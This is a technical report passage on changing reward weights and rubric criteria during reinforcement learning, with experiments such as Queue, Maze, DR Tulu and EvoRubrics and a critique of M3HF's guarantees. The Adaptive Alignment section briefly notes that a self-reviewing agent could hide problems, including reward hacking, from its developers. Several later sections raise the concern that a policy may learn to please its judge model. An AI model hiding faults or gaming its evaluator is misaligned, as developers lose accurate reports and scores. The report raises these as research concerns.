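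Their experiments therefore measure task success. In Queue, an agent in line for food can wait its turn or cut ahead, while its energy runs down and more customers may suddenly arrive. In Maze, the agent has to reach a goal while deadlines get shorter, hazards appear and the penalty for moving grows. The main results are averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Queue return | Queue success | Maze return | Maze success |
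|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights set by a rule for each type of event | −3.5 | 25% | 10.4 | 0.01% |
| Trained only on the scored return | 15.0 | 1% | 85.6 | 0.05% |
| Trained only on success | −5.6 | 47% | −15.3 | 61% |
| Dynamic Preference Inference | 10.3 | 40% | 30.2 | 59% |
| Detailed rules using events, time and energy | 14.4 | 49% | 40.3 | 63% |

Dynamic Preference Inference did far better than the simple rules. Agents trained on a single measure beat it on that measure but did badly on the other, so its achievement is scoring reasonably well on both. Some of the other comparisons are weak, because an agent with fixed weights succeeded in only 10% of Queue episodes, while one acting at random succeeded in 17%.

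The detailed rules had the best average success in both environments and a higher return than the inferred weights. In a third test, where a simulated cheetah had to run with limited energy, the detailed rules succeeded almost every time, compared with 81% for Dynamic Preference Inference and 53% for simpler rules. The rules had access to event signals that the inference method did not. A developer who has such signals and knows how they should change the priorities may get better results by writing rules than by inferring weights.

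The return used for scoring has the same weights throughout these tests, so the standard of good performance never changes. The agent's circumstances do change, and the inferred weights help it adapt. This is fairly close to the case of an owner who wants speed at lunch and tidiness before an inspection, if the agent could learn which priority applies in each situation. The tests don't cover an owner who simply changes her mind, because nothing in the agent's surroundings would reveal the change.

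### Inferring the weights from behaviour

An owner who can't state her weights may be able to show them by working a shift herself. Barrett and Narayanan pointed out that the set of optimal policies can also be used to infer weights from behavior. If she works in the style of D and is acting in her own best interest, her delivery weight must lie between 0.5 and 0.8. Each further action she takes can narrow the range.

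The same logic gives a crude test for drift. If she works like A in January and like B in June, no single weight fits both, so either her preferences changed or she made a mistake. The test can't detect a move from 0.78 to 0.52, but D is the best policy at both weights, so the choice of policy wouldn't change.

In *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023) trained a network to infer the weights directly from demonstrations. Their algorithm, DWPI, first trains an agent that can act under many weightings. It then runs the agent with random weights and records the total reward for each term. A second, small network learns to predict the weights from those totals. Real demonstrators waste time, so DWPI adds unnecessary steps to 75% of the training records.

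The simplest test was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine must balance a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it. DWPI inferred a weight in the correct range for all ten treasures, from both efficient and slightly wasteful demonstrations. Two earlier methods, which retrain an agent for every guess at the weights, did so for eight or nine. DWPI also took 71% to 77% less time on this task, and about 16% less in a traffic simulation. Once trained, it inferred the weights from a new demonstration in under a second.

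Its results were less clear in a game of collecting coloured items alongside another agent. One demonstrator had a weight of 0.30 on red items and 0.15 on green ones. DWPI inferred weights of 0.07 and 0.28 from that demonstrator's efficient demonstrations, reversing their order of importance. It inferred nearly the same weights for two other demonstrators, whose true weights on red were 0.16 and 0.11. The three may have behaved so similarly that DWPI could not distinguish them by their rewards. If so, the error does little harm while the agent plays the same game, but the inferred weights could be badly wrong in a new one.

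All the demonstrators were trained agents with fixed weights, and Lu, Mannion and Mason leave human demonstrations to future work. People are inconsistent in more ways than taking an extra step or two. An owner in a hurry might leave plates on the floor even though she cares a lot about tidiness, and DWPI would infer her preferences from that behavior.

### Switching policies in response to a user

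Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose combining these parts in a deployed system. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* had described a process in which users review the results and select another policy by hand. In Harland and colleagues' proposal, the agent does this instead. It starts with a default policy, or one that suited the same user before, and watches her reactions, such as her facial expression or the sounds she makes. It then judges what went wrong and switches policy. The policies themselves don't change, so no learning takes place in the usual sense.

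As an example of how to read a reaction, they suggest changing the weight of objective i by

α_i × reaction × (observed reward − ideal reward) − τ_i

Here the reaction is a standardised number that is negative when the user is displeased, α_i sets the step size, and τ_i is a threshold. Suppose the owner frowns (−1) after a shift with a tidiness of 2, and her ideal is 9. With α at 0.05 and τ at 0.1, the tidiness weight rises by 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25. If she had smiled, the weight would have fallen, which makes sense because she was evidently happy with less tidiness. However, the formula as printed also subtracts 0.1 from the weight of an objective that exactly met its ideal, which is a flaw because a threshold would normally leave that weight unchanged.

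The agent could then jump to the best policy for the new weights, or it could take one step along the Pareto front, from A to D, and move on to B only after another complaint. Harland and colleagues expect small steps to feel more stable to the user but to be slower when a large change is needed. Small steps also limit the damage if the agent misreads a frown. The owner may have frowned at the mess, the slow service or a message on her phone, and the framework depends on the agent telling these causes apart.

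They acknowledge other weaknesses. The agent corrects itself only after it has done something the user dislikes, so it may need to explain or repair what it did. Users also change their behaviour as they learn how the system responds. An agent that reviews itself could hide problems from its developers, including reward hacking.

*Adaptive Alignment* is a proposal and reports no experiments, but later work addresses parts of it. Dynamic Preference Inference shows that an agent can change its own trade-offs while running, but it does so in response to deadlines and hazards, with no user present. In *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025), users state their preferences between objectives during learning, which is a more direct signal than a facial expression. Neither tests whether an agent can tell from a person's reaction which objective it got wrong.

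### The limits of a fixed list of terms

Learning in advance becomes harder as the number of reward terms grows. If a developer wants to train at every combination of weights in steps of 0.1, two terms give 11 combinations, five give 1,001 and ten give 92,378. Barrett and Narayanan avoid such a grid, but the work in each update of their algorithm can still grow by a factor of up to

n^(2⌊d/2⌋)

where d is the number of terms, n is the number of return combinations it has to keep, and ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. With n = 10, that is 10,000 for four terms and ten billion for ten.

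They reply that these are worst cases. Few problems that researchers studied in 2008 had more than five terms, and the reward mixtures described so far in this report mostly have between two and seven. Known limits on the weights also reduce the computation. Ruling out negative weights cuts it by a factor of about 2^d, or roughly a thousand for ten terms. The number of policies worth keeping has also been small where researchers have counted it, with six in the resource game, seven in Minecart and ten in Deep Sea Treasure. However, those are all toy problems with two or three terms, so they are weak evidence about a chatbot with twenty.

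A concern that no existing reward term covers is a more basic problem. Suppose the owner's new neighbours complain about noise. No weighting of delivery and tidiness expresses a wish for quiet. She may find that B happens to be the quietest of the three policies and ask for it, but none of them puts plates down gently, because training never rewarded that. A weight-conditioned network has the same problem because it has no input for a noise weight. Rescoring old experience helps only if the recordings contain enough information to work out how loud each shift was.

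Harland and colleagues note that if the owner stays unhappy whichever policy the agent tries, this suggests an objective is missing, which the developers can take into account when they next revise the system. If the missing objective is noise, the existing policies would still be worth keeping. The developers could run each one for a few shifts with a microphone to measure its return on the new noise term, then start training for a quieter kitchen from the best of them. Harland and colleagues also recommend combining their approach with methods that predict preferences in advance, so that it has less to correct.

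## Replacing the reward terms during training

A kitchen owner who wants less noise needs a new reward term, because none of the existing terms measures noise. She also needs one if every shift already gets the maximum score on every term, because all the shifts then have the same total reward under any weighting.

Adding a reward term usually requires writing code for a robot or a game, but for a language model it can require only writing a sentence. Many developers now score open-ended answers with a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. A second language model, called the judge, decides how well an answer meets each criterion, and each criterion acts as a reward term with its own weight. Because language models can also write criteria, several research groups have automated both adding and retiring them.

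### When every answer passes

In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a rubric for grading answers about how a diabetic should store insulin. An answer earns 10 points for the right temperatures and storage times and 7 for a warning about sunlight and heat. It loses 10 if it claims that insulin can be frozen or kept too warm. Dividing the total by the 17 positive points gives a score of 1 for a faultless answer and 0.59 for one whose only fault is omitting the warning.

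If the policy produces eight answers and all of them score 1, every advantage under GRPO is zero, even though the answers may differ in ways that matter to a patient. In Guan and colleagues' example, one answer gave the room-temperature storage limit for a particular long-acting insulin, up to 56 days, while the rubric included only a general limit of 28 days.

A new criterion can reward that difference. Suppose it is worth 7 points and three of the eight answers meet it. Those three score 24/24 (1), and the other five score 17/24 (0.71). After GRPO normalizes the scores, the three have an advantage of 1.29 and the five have an advantage of −0.77.

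The advantages would be the same if the new criterion were worth only 1 point, or if the developer deleted the three saturated criteria, because the answers differ only on the new criterion. Retiring a saturated criterion saves the judge some work and makes room for others.

### DR Tulu step by step

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026; first published in November 2025) applied this idea to deep research, in which a model searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a long answer with citations. Complete criteria for such answers are hard to write in advance because a good answer may contain facts that nobody had looked up when training began.

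Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and a language model writes initial criteria from the results. These criteria apply throughout training. At every training step, the system does the following for each question.

1. The policy searches and writes a group of answers.
2. A language model reads the question, all the answers, the material they found and the existing criteria. It writes up to five new criteria that separate the better answers from the worse ones. Positive criteria describe strengths or newly found facts, and negative ones describe faults, such as copying a source word for word.
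3. The new criteria join the active set for that question.
4. The judge scores every answer on the permanent and active criteria, and GRPO updates the policy.
5. The system calculates the standard deviation of the scores on each active criterion. It deletes any criterion with a standard deviation of zero and keeps a limited number of those with the highest values.

GPT-4.1 wrote the new criteria, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers. GPT-4.1 was instructed to ignore anything all the answers had in common, and to return an empty list if the existing criteria already covered the differences. It also had more information than the policy, because it could compare several answers and all the information found while producing them.

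A new criterion affects the policy in the same step that creates it, before there is any evidence that it is good. The limit on the active set then favours criteria that split the group of answers evenly. With eight answers, a pass-or-fail criterion has a standard deviation of 0.50 if four pass and 0.33 if only one fails. At equal weights, a criterion about style that divides the answers in half could therefore replace one that identifies a dangerous mistake in a single answer.

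A criterion that no answer meets also has a standard deviation of zero, so the system deletes it. This removes impossible criteria, but it can also remove criteria for skills that the policy hasn't learned yet.

### How much the new criteria helped DR Tulu

The model has 8 billion parameters. Its average score across four benchmarks of long answers rose from 53.9 after supervised training to 65.6 after reinforcement learning, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research system.

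New criteria probably account for only a small part of that 11.7-point gain. In a separate comparison, Shao and colleagues trained one model on the initial criteria alone and another with new criteria added at every step. Averaged over three of the benchmarks, the model with fixed criteria scored up to 2 points lower. The gap widened during training, as one would expect if answers gradually came to score the same on fixed criteria.

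Searching the web before writing the initial criteria also helped. After 500 steps with fixed criteria, the average score over four benchmarks was 56.7 with search-based criteria and 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote from memory. One reason may be that searching makes criteria more specific. Of the criteria written from memory, 22% stated a particular fact that the answer should contain, compared with 56% of the search-based ones and 52% of those added during training.

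A much smaller experiment gives the clearest example of a missing term. Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The only initial criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some answers contained Python code instead of a survey. One program loaded and compared questionnaire responses from a file, so the model had apparently treated "survey" as meaning a questionnaire.

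In the run that added criteria, the criterion writer added one that penalised code after code appeared in the answers. Answers with code then became less common than in the run with the static rubric. Reweighting the static rubric could not have done this, because its only criterion was unrelated to code.

The experiment covers one question, with one run per method, and the static rubric was deliberately minimal. A developer might have avoided the problem by writing "the answer should be a survey paper in prose" at the start. But foreseeing every odd behavior of a model would be hard, and the system found this one without help.

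The criterion writer doesn't have to be a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting model, both wrote the criteria and judged the answers, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models in those roles.

### How criteria enter, stay and leave

Later systems differ mainly in which criteria they keep. OnlineRubrics (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) accumulates them. According to *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), OnlineRubrics uses a strong outside model to compare pairs of answers at each step and write criteria that explain the difference. It then removes duplicates and adds the rest to a growing pool.

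EvoRubric, the system from Guan and colleagues, gives each question two to eight fixed base criteria and a changing memory of at most ten others. The policy writes the new criteria in four candidate sets, and a frozen copy of the starting model rejects those it classifies as invalid. The set whose scores agree best with the other sets' scores can then enter the memory. A criterion leaves the memory when every answer satisfies it, or when the memory is full and it is the oldest.

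Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERPO*, adapt a model to a set of test questions with no reference answers or human feedback. Frozen copies of the starting model write and judge the criteria. For each question, SERPO stores examples of good, middling and bad answers, as ranked by the current rubric, and rates each criterion by

usefulness = 4 × variance of its scores × agreement with the good-to-bad ranking

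Agreement is the share of comparisons in which the criterion favours the better-ranked answer minus the share in which it favours the worse one, with negative values set to zero. SERPO deletes a criterion only if its rating falls in the lowest fraction for three rounds in a row, and one better round resets the count. This recoverable elimination prevents a single unusual batch from removing a useful criterion.

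*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes its scoring criteria as little as possible. One version keeps a separate rubric for each request and replaces a criterion only when all eight outputs get full marks on it. It rewrites at most three criteria at a time and leaves the others and their scores unchanged. Another version uses one rubric for all requests of the same type and revises it five times during training.

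| System | What it keeps | How a criterion enters | When a criterion leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Initial criteria from a web search | A model contrasts the current answers | Its scores don't vary, or others vary more |
| OnlineRubrics | A growing pool | An outside model compares pairs of answers | Ding and colleagues describe no rule for this |
| EvoRubric | Fixed base criteria | The policy proposes it, a frozen copy accepts it and other sets agree | All answers satisfy it, or it is the oldest in a full memory |
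| SERPO | Criteria that match its ranking of answers | A frozen model contrasts stored answers | It is at risk three rounds in a row |
| RARE, one rubric per request | Every criterion that some output fails | A model writes it to replace a saturated one | All eight outputs get full marks |
| RARE, shared rubric | The number of criteria and their maximum points | A model revises the rubric and tests it on at least 12 outputs | A scheduled revision rewrites it |

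Eight perfect scores are weak evidence that a policy has mastered a criterion, because a policy that meets it 90% of the time will pass eight times in a row 43% of the time. Tian and colleagues took 940 cases in which RARE had replaced saturated criteria and sampled eight new outputs per case at each of two later points in training. All eight outputs still got full marks on the old criteria in 56% of cases at the first point and 66% at the second. Individual outputs got full marks 87% and 90% of the time.

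So the policy still met most of the retired requirements, but in a third of cases or more, at least one output fell short. A safer system could remove a saturated criterion from the reward but still test it from time to time, and restore it if outputs started to fail. It could also score answers on new criteria for a few rounds before counting those scores towards the reward. Both checks would need extra calls to the judge.

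### One revision, tested from the same checkpoint

Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts. They then had GPT-5.4 score its scripts for 596 new requests on 12 fixed measures, such as whether events follow logically and whether the ending resolves what came before. Each measure was worth 0 to 2 points, and the researchers scaled the total to 100. During training, Qwen3.7-Plus judged the scripts instead.

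One experiment isolated the effect of a single change to the shared rubric by splitting training in two at the first accepted revision. Both branches started with the same model, optimiser state, random state and data order. One branch kept the old rubric while the other used the revised one, and both rubrics stayed fixed for 20 steps. The experiment was run once each for 2D animation, 3D and stop-motion animation, and live action.

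On average, the branch with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20. It finished ahead for all three types of video.

This is a better test than most of those in earlier sections, because the branches differ only in their criteria. But 0.79 points out of 100 is a small lead, and with one pair of runs for each type of video, some of it could be chance. GPT-5.4 also wrote the revised criteria and scored the results, so training on those criteria may have partly taught the policy to write what GPT-5.4 scores highly.

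The full training runs, averaged over four random seeds, give a broader comparison.

| Criteria used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training on scripts | 63.66 |
| Fixed, shared by all requests of one type | 72.81 |
| Revised five times, shared | 73.89 |
| Fixed, separate for each request | 71.98 |
| Separate, with replacements that reward strengths | 73.96 |
| Separate, with replacements that target flaws | 75.80 |
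| Separate, with DR Tulu's update rule | 70.37 |

Fixed criteria produced most of the improvement. The best version of RARE beat its own fixed baseline by 3.82 points, but the better of the two fixed rubrics by only 2.99. Replacement criteria that targeted flaws worked better than those that rewarded strengths, and they were more likely to separate outputs that had previously tied.

In one example, all eight scripts for a ghost story included everything requested, so they all got full marks for coverage. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained what had happened. A script whose ghost turned out to be a fear of failure got zero, because that left the supernatural events unexplained.

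Human ratings reduce the concern about GPT-5.4's taste. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. Each pair received three ratings. The majority preferred the version with flaw-targeting replacements in 38 pairs and the one with fixed criteria in 13. The other nine were ties or had no majority. These ratings didn't cover the shared rubric that the 20-step comparison tested.

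DR Tulu's update rule did worse than fixed criteria in Tian and colleagues' test. They tested only the rule, in a task without web searches, so their result doesn't contradict Shao and colleagues'. On medical questions, Guan and colleagues' version of DR Tulu's approach did better than fixed criteria, scoring 42.25 compared with 38.89. Whether adding criteria helps seems to depend on the task and on which old criteria the system keeps.

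### Changing criteria against fixed expert ones

The fixed rubrics in those comparisons came from language models. Ding and colleagues used the criteria that medical experts wrote for HealthBench, a collection of health questions, as a stronger baseline. Their system, EvoRubrics, is different from EvoRubric. EvoRubrics trains two small add-ons to the same language model, one to answer questions and one to write rubrics.

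At each step, EvoRubrics produces four answers and four rubrics for a question, and a judge scores every answer on every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward has four equal parts: how much it separates the answers, how varied its criteria are, how closely it resembles the expert rubric, and how much it helps the model improve an answer. The system stores no criteria between steps, so what it learns about writing rubrics carries over through the trained rubric writer.

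Ding and colleagues trained on 4,000 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 harder ones. The table shows the percentage of available expert rubric points that models with 4 and 8 billion parameters earned on the test questions.

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.48 | 25.92 |
| Supervised examples only | 23.75 | 34.27 |
| Fixed expert rubrics | 27.75 | 38.33 |
| OnlineRubrics | 8.04 | 37.74 |
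| EvoRubrics | 36.64 | 42.27 |

Models trained with EvoRubrics scored higher than those trained with fixed expert rubrics, by 8.9 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger one. This is surprising because the test also uses expert rubrics, so the baseline trained on the same kind of criteria used to score it.

Several things make the result less certain. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that learned what this judge scores highly would also do well on the test. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and OnlineRubrics' collapse with the smaller model suggests that a single run can fail badly. EvoRubrics also made 16 judgements per question, compared with four for the baseline, and training took 78% longer.

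Changing the criteria during training accounts for only part of the lead over expert rubrics. When Ding and colleagues froze the rubric writer, the smaller model still did better than with the expert rubrics, although not as well as with the full system. They suggest that rubrics from the same underlying model are easier for the policy to learn from. Averaging over four rubrics may also have made the reward less noisy.

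A version that never saw the expert rubrics scored 34.00 with the smaller model, well above the 27.75 from training on those rubrics directly. On another set of medical questions, however, it scored 41.70, compared with 56.04 for the untrained model and 60.50 for the version with expert guidance. Training on the fixed expert rubrics lowered the score almost as much, to 42.16. The best results came from having the rubric writer create its own criteria with the expert rubrics as a guide.

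### Who decides that a criterion is good

In most of these systems, one model proposes the criteria, the same or another model scores answers on them, and a formula determines which criteria to keep. The formula mostly measures whether a criterion gives the policy's current answers different scores. Such differences are useful for training, but people may not care about them. The criteria therefore change with the policy's weaknesses, as judged by a model, rather than with people's preferences.

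Some of the selection rules would hinder adaptation when users change their minds. Suppose users once preferred long answers and now want short ones. SERPO's stored good answers would be long and its bad ones short, because the old rubric ranked them. A new criterion that rewards brevity would contradict that ranking, so its usefulness would be zero. It would get almost no weight in the reward, and SERPO would probably delete it after three rounds. EvoRubric's test of agreement between candidate sets could have a similar effect, since a set would fail if it were the only one that rewarded brevity.

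Models also accept bad criteria. Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics checked the criteria in EvoRubric's memory for 20 questions after each pass through the training data. When the frozen copy screened new criteria, the share of invalid criteria in memory rose from 1.1% after the first pass to 5.1% after the fourth. Without the screening, it rose from 12.1% to 39.1%. Common problems included factual errors and unrequested demands for a particular style or length.

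Benchmark scores may not reveal invalid criteria. Without screening, more than a third of EvoRubric's final criteria were invalid, but its HealthBench score fell by only 2 points, from 45.13 to 43.13. On another medical benchmark, its score fell by 5.9 points, to below that of the untrained model.

Defenders of these systems can reply that people still choose the overall goals and the new criteria only add detail. A patient who asks how to store insulin already wants the right storage time for her type of insulin, even if nobody has written that down. On this view, the criterion writer finds faults that the original terms missed, like the kitchen owner who notices plates on the floor, and what people want stays the same.

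The systems also limit how far their criteria can drift. In EvoRubric, the fixed base criteria and the changing ones contribute scores with the same range, from −1 to 1, so new criteria can't gradually crowd out the old ones as they could in M3HF's reward pool. DR Tulu never removes its initial criteria, and EvoRubrics rewards rubrics that resemble the experts'.

Humans can also write the starting criteria, though this made little difference in the one direct test. EvoRubric scored 45.13 on HealthBench when it started from model-written criteria and 44.64 when it started from expert-written ones, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. With fixed criteria, by contrast, switching from model-written to expert-written ones raised the score from 38.89 to 41.83.

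This reply works well as long as people's wishes stay the same, as they do in all these experiments. If wishes change, a fixed anchor keeps rewarding what people wanted when someone wrote it. For example, experts who once asked for thorough answers might later prefer brief ones, but the rubric would still give points for thoroughness. A system could follow such a change if it showed the criterion writer recent complaints or comparisons and also let people revise the base criteria.

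## Whether changing weights keeps learning stable

In most of the methods described so far, the policy and the weights both change during training. The policy learns under the current weights, and its scores, or people's comments on its behaviour, then determine the next weights. Adding or retiring a reward term is also a weight change, from zero or to zero. Policy learning and weight adjustment can each work well alone and still cause trouble in combination. If the weights change in response to a fault that the policy is already correcting, they overshoot, and the policy then has to unlearn what it learned from the extra weight.

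### Why the weights usually move more slowly

Lu and colleagues write their gradient method as one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to find the best policy for given weights, and the outer one is to find the weights whose best policy does best on the unweighted sum of the terms. Solving this exactly would require training a policy to completion for every candidate set of weights, so they adjust the weights after every training step, using the gradients of a policy that is still learning.

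This shortcut works if the policy can keep up with the weights, and the usual way to ensure that is to change the weights much more slowly than the policy. The policy then trains on an almost fixed reward and gets close to the best behaviour for that reward, so its scores reflect the current weights rather than earlier ones. Mathematicians call this a two-timescale argument. In its standard form, the weights' step size shrinks towards zero relative to the policy's as training continues.

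A simple model gives an idea of how much more slowly the weights need to change than the agents learn. Suppose the kitchen's tidiness is 2, the owner wants 6, and each tidiness weight corresponds to a level of tidiness that the agents would eventually reach. At every step, the agents close a tenth of the gap between the kitchen's current tidiness and that level, while the weight rule raises the level by a fraction c of the current shortfall from 6.

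- If c is 0.025 or less, tidiness rises to 6 without overshooting.
- If c is 0.1, so that both loops are equally fast, tidiness reaches about 6.8 at step 35 and then swings back.
- If c is more than 1, the swings grow instead of dying out.

In this model, the weights have to move at least four times more slowly than the policy to avoid overshooting. Real policies don't learn at a constant rate, so the factor will differ. The two-timescale argument also assumes that the best policy changes smoothly with the weights, which isn't true when two policies tie for best. In the earlier example with a Lagrange multiplier, training keeps alternating between policies A and B no matter how slowly the multiplier moves.

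Lu and colleagues' convergence theorem covers the weights but not the policy. It assumes that the update rates add up to a finite total, so the weights must eventually settle. They would settle even if random numbers of limited size replaced the gradient scores in the update, so the theorem doesn't show that they settle at good values. In the derivation, the policy's learning rate shrinks on the same schedule. Standard convergence proofs for gradient methods require step sizes that add up to infinity, because otherwise training can stop short of the optimum.

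*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (2023) assumes that an adversary chooses the reward for each episode and may take all earlier episodes into account. This covers any rule that sets the weights between episodes from the policy's past behaviour. Son and colleagues' guarantee for discounted preference data doesn't cover such rules, because their comparisons come from a fixed dataset that the policy can't influence.

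### Experience and value estimates from the old reward

Some algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, including rewards that may be out of date. Suppose the owner lowers the delivery weight from 0.7 to 0.6, which makes B better than A. If the agent learns from a mixture of old and new rewards, its effective weight lies between the two. That weight stays above 7/11, where A and B tie, until 64% of the stored steps are new. With a memory of a million steps, the agent would keep preferring A for about 640,000 steps after the change.

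*PEBBLE* (2021) solves this problem by recalculating every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. Earlier researchers had avoided stale rewards by training only on fresh experience, which requires much more experience. *PEBBLE* trained simulated robots with a reward model fitted to comparisons. In a test on a four-legged walking robot, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per version, relabelling the stored rewards clearly improved performance on its own. A program with a fixed reward made the comparisons, so the reward model changed because it received more data, not because preferences had drifted.

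When old experience can't be relabelled, for example because the reward gains a noise term but the recordings have no sound, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) offers the alternative of deleting old samples close to newly observed ones. In the kitchen, the agent would discard its old records of the delivery counter once it had new ones, and keep its records of places it hadn't revisited. The experiments covered changing rewards in settings that were easy to explore, and the paper leaves larger and harder ones to future work.

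Correct rewards in memory don't immediately correct the value function, a second network that many algorithms train to predict future return. It learns partly from its own predictions, using the target

current reward + γ × predicted value of the next situation

where γ is the discount on later rewards. After a weight change, the first part is up to date but the second still reflects the old reward. If γ is 0.99 and every prediction is wrong by the same amount, a full round of updates removes only 1% of the error, so halving it takes 69 rounds.

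After the weights change, algorithms that use longer stretches of actual reward correct their outdated value estimates faster. With the settings that Wang and colleagues list for M3HF, if the network fits its targets exactly, each round would remove about 17% of the error in these estimates, so four rounds would about halve it. Their agents train for 200 iterations between reviews, so outdated estimates are probably a minor problem for M3HF.

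Changing weights can seriously destabilise learning when the reward changes at every step. *Dual-Force* (2025) describes a method for learning several distinct behaviours from a fixed dataset, with a reward that changes partly because of adjustable multipliers. The value function often gets only one gradient step before the reward changes again. According to the paper, this can destabilise the value function and then cause the whole procedure to collapse. The method addresses this by giving both the value function and the policy an encoding of the current reward, much like the weight-conditioned networks described earlier. Both can then treat a changed reward as a new task instead of as contradictory evidence about the old one.

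A changing reward also makes value estimates noisier. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) studies agents that learn a reward and a policy together. It splits the reward into a fixed part and a changing part and finds that the variance of each contributes to the variance of the value estimates.

In its usual form, GRPO avoids both kinds of staleness because it has no value function and compares fresh outputs that a program or judge has scored under the same reward weights. Changing those weights every few steps is therefore less risky when training a language model with GRPO than when training a robot on a large store of old experience.

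### M3HF's guarantee against bad feedback

Even if stale rewards cause no trouble, a bad comment can still teach the agents something harmful. Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that such harm stays limited. In the version published at ICML, their Proposition 4.2 covers any sequence of comments and doesn't require reviewers' errors to average out to zero. Leaving aside a small allowance for imperfect training, it states that after any number of feedback rounds

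total change in task return ≥ sum of the gains in all helpful rounds − δ

where δ is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. In other words, gains from helpful comments accumulate, while harmful comments together cost at most one limited drop.

A simple counterexample, which isn't in the paper, shows that the proposition doesn't hold in general. Suppose the task return rises by 10 and then falls by 10, twice. The gains add up to 20 and the largest drop is 10, so the proposition implies an overall gain of at least 10, but the return ends where it started. A larger δ only delays the problem. After 100 such cycles, the gains add up to 1,000 and the overall change is still zero.

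The mistake is in the first step of the proof, which sets the difference in return between one helpful round and the next equal to the gain from a single round and leaves out any harmful rounds in between. The agents cannot recover from those harmful rounds before the next helpful one, because the proof counts every round with a positive change as helpful. The equation therefore holds only if none of the rounds in between did any harm.

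The second step is the claim that the agents recover because the algorithm reduces the weight of a bad term and eventually sets it to zero. The published rule doesn't guarantee that the weight reaches zero, since it lowers a rejected term's weight only once. Even if the weight reached zero, the agents would still need time to unlearn what they had learned from the term.

The algorithm could save the policy and the weights before each round and restore both if the task score falls. With perfect measurements, a harmful round would then waste only training time. However, this would also prevent the agents from learning anything better that requires a temporary fall in the score, such as a new way of dividing up the work.

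The error in the proof matters less for M3HF as tested than it would for a long-running system, because with at most five reviews, the total loss can't exceed five times the largest single drop. The experiment with misleading comments is better evidence of robustness than the proposition, although the comments were mild.

### How much one bad round can cost

Wang and colleagues also try to calculate the size of the single drop. Their Lemma B.1 compares the best policy for one mixture of rewards with the best policy for a slightly different mixture. It states that the loss on the original task reward is at most

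2 / (1 − γ) × largest difference between the two mixed rewards

where the difference is for a single step. If this were true, small changes in the weights could do only slight damage to the original task.

The kitchen example, which is again not from the paper, provides a counterexample. Suppose delivery is the original reward, A and B are the only policies, and the agents choose between them once and receive the whole return immediately. When the delivery weight falls from 0.6365 to 0.6362, it passes 7/11, where the policies tie, and the best policy changes from A to B. The mixed reward of either policy changes by at most 0.0024. With γ at 0.99, by the lemma, the delivery return should fall by at most 0.48, but it falls from 10 to 6.

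The standard bound has the same formula but limits the loss on the mixed reward. Let d be the most that any policy's return can change when the weights change. The new best policy is at least as good as the old one under the new weights. Each policy's return under the old weights differs from its return under the new weights by at most d, so the new policy can be at most 2d worse than the old one under the old weights. In the example, B is 0.0015 worse than A under the old weights, because its extra 7 points of tidiness almost make up for the 4 points it loses on delivery.

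How much of the original task the agents will give up depends on the other reward terms. If the original reward has a weight of 0.14, as in M3HF's worked example after five comments, the agents benefit from giving up as many as six points of the original reward for each point they gain on the other terms. Keeping more weight on the original reward, or capping the total that the other terms can add, would limit the damage more directly.

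The drop is still bounded, because the rewards are bounded and the agents can't lose more than the whole range of possible returns. But a single drop within that range could erase everything they have learned. Even if the lemma were correct, its bound would be too loose to be much use in this kitchen. With γ at 0.99 and 200 points for a delivery, the formula limits the drop after the first helpful comment to about 10,000 points, while a perfect episode is worth less than 230.

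In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) explains these jumps more generally. A slight change in the reward changes the best achievable return only slightly, but it can change the best policy abruptly if two actions are nearly tied. Xu argues that such ties are common in language models because many different answers or lines of reasoning can earn the same reward. The jumps can also be useful. If two answers are equally correct, a tiny length penalty is enough to make the model prefer the shorter one.

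Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, which gives the policy a bonus for keeping its choices random, makes the policy change smoothly with the reward. In the kitchen, an agent with this bonus would choose A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B) / temperature))

where the scores are weighted totals and a higher temperature makes the choice more random. At a temperature of 1, lowering the delivery weight from 0.64 to 0.63 reduces the chance of choosing A from 51% to 48%. The average delivery return falls from 8.04 to 7.93 instead of from 10 to 6. The cost is that the agents sometimes make worse choices. At a delivery weight of 0.9, where A is clearly better, they still choose B about 5% of the time.

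M3HF uses an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01. If that were the temperature in this example, the chance of choosing A would still fall from 98% to 0.1%, so a bonus of that size may do little to prevent jumps. Gradual training may help more, because agents near a tie have little to gain by switching and may keep their old policy for a long time. Lemma B.1 doesn't account for this because it compares policies that have fully adapted to their rewards.

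A set with more intermediate policies also has smaller jumps in return. With the intermediate policy D from the stored set, the delivery return falls from 10 to 9 at a weight of 0.8 and from 9 to 6 at a weight of 0.5.

### Noise in the task-score check

Proposition 4.2 also assumes that the algorithm measures changes in the task score accurately. In practice, M3HF estimates each change from a limited number of episodes. If a new term lowers the true task score by 5 points and the measured change has a standard error of 10, the measured change will be positive 31% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. In those cases, the β step raises the weight of a harmful term. Four times as many episodes would halve the standard error and reduce this chance to 16%.

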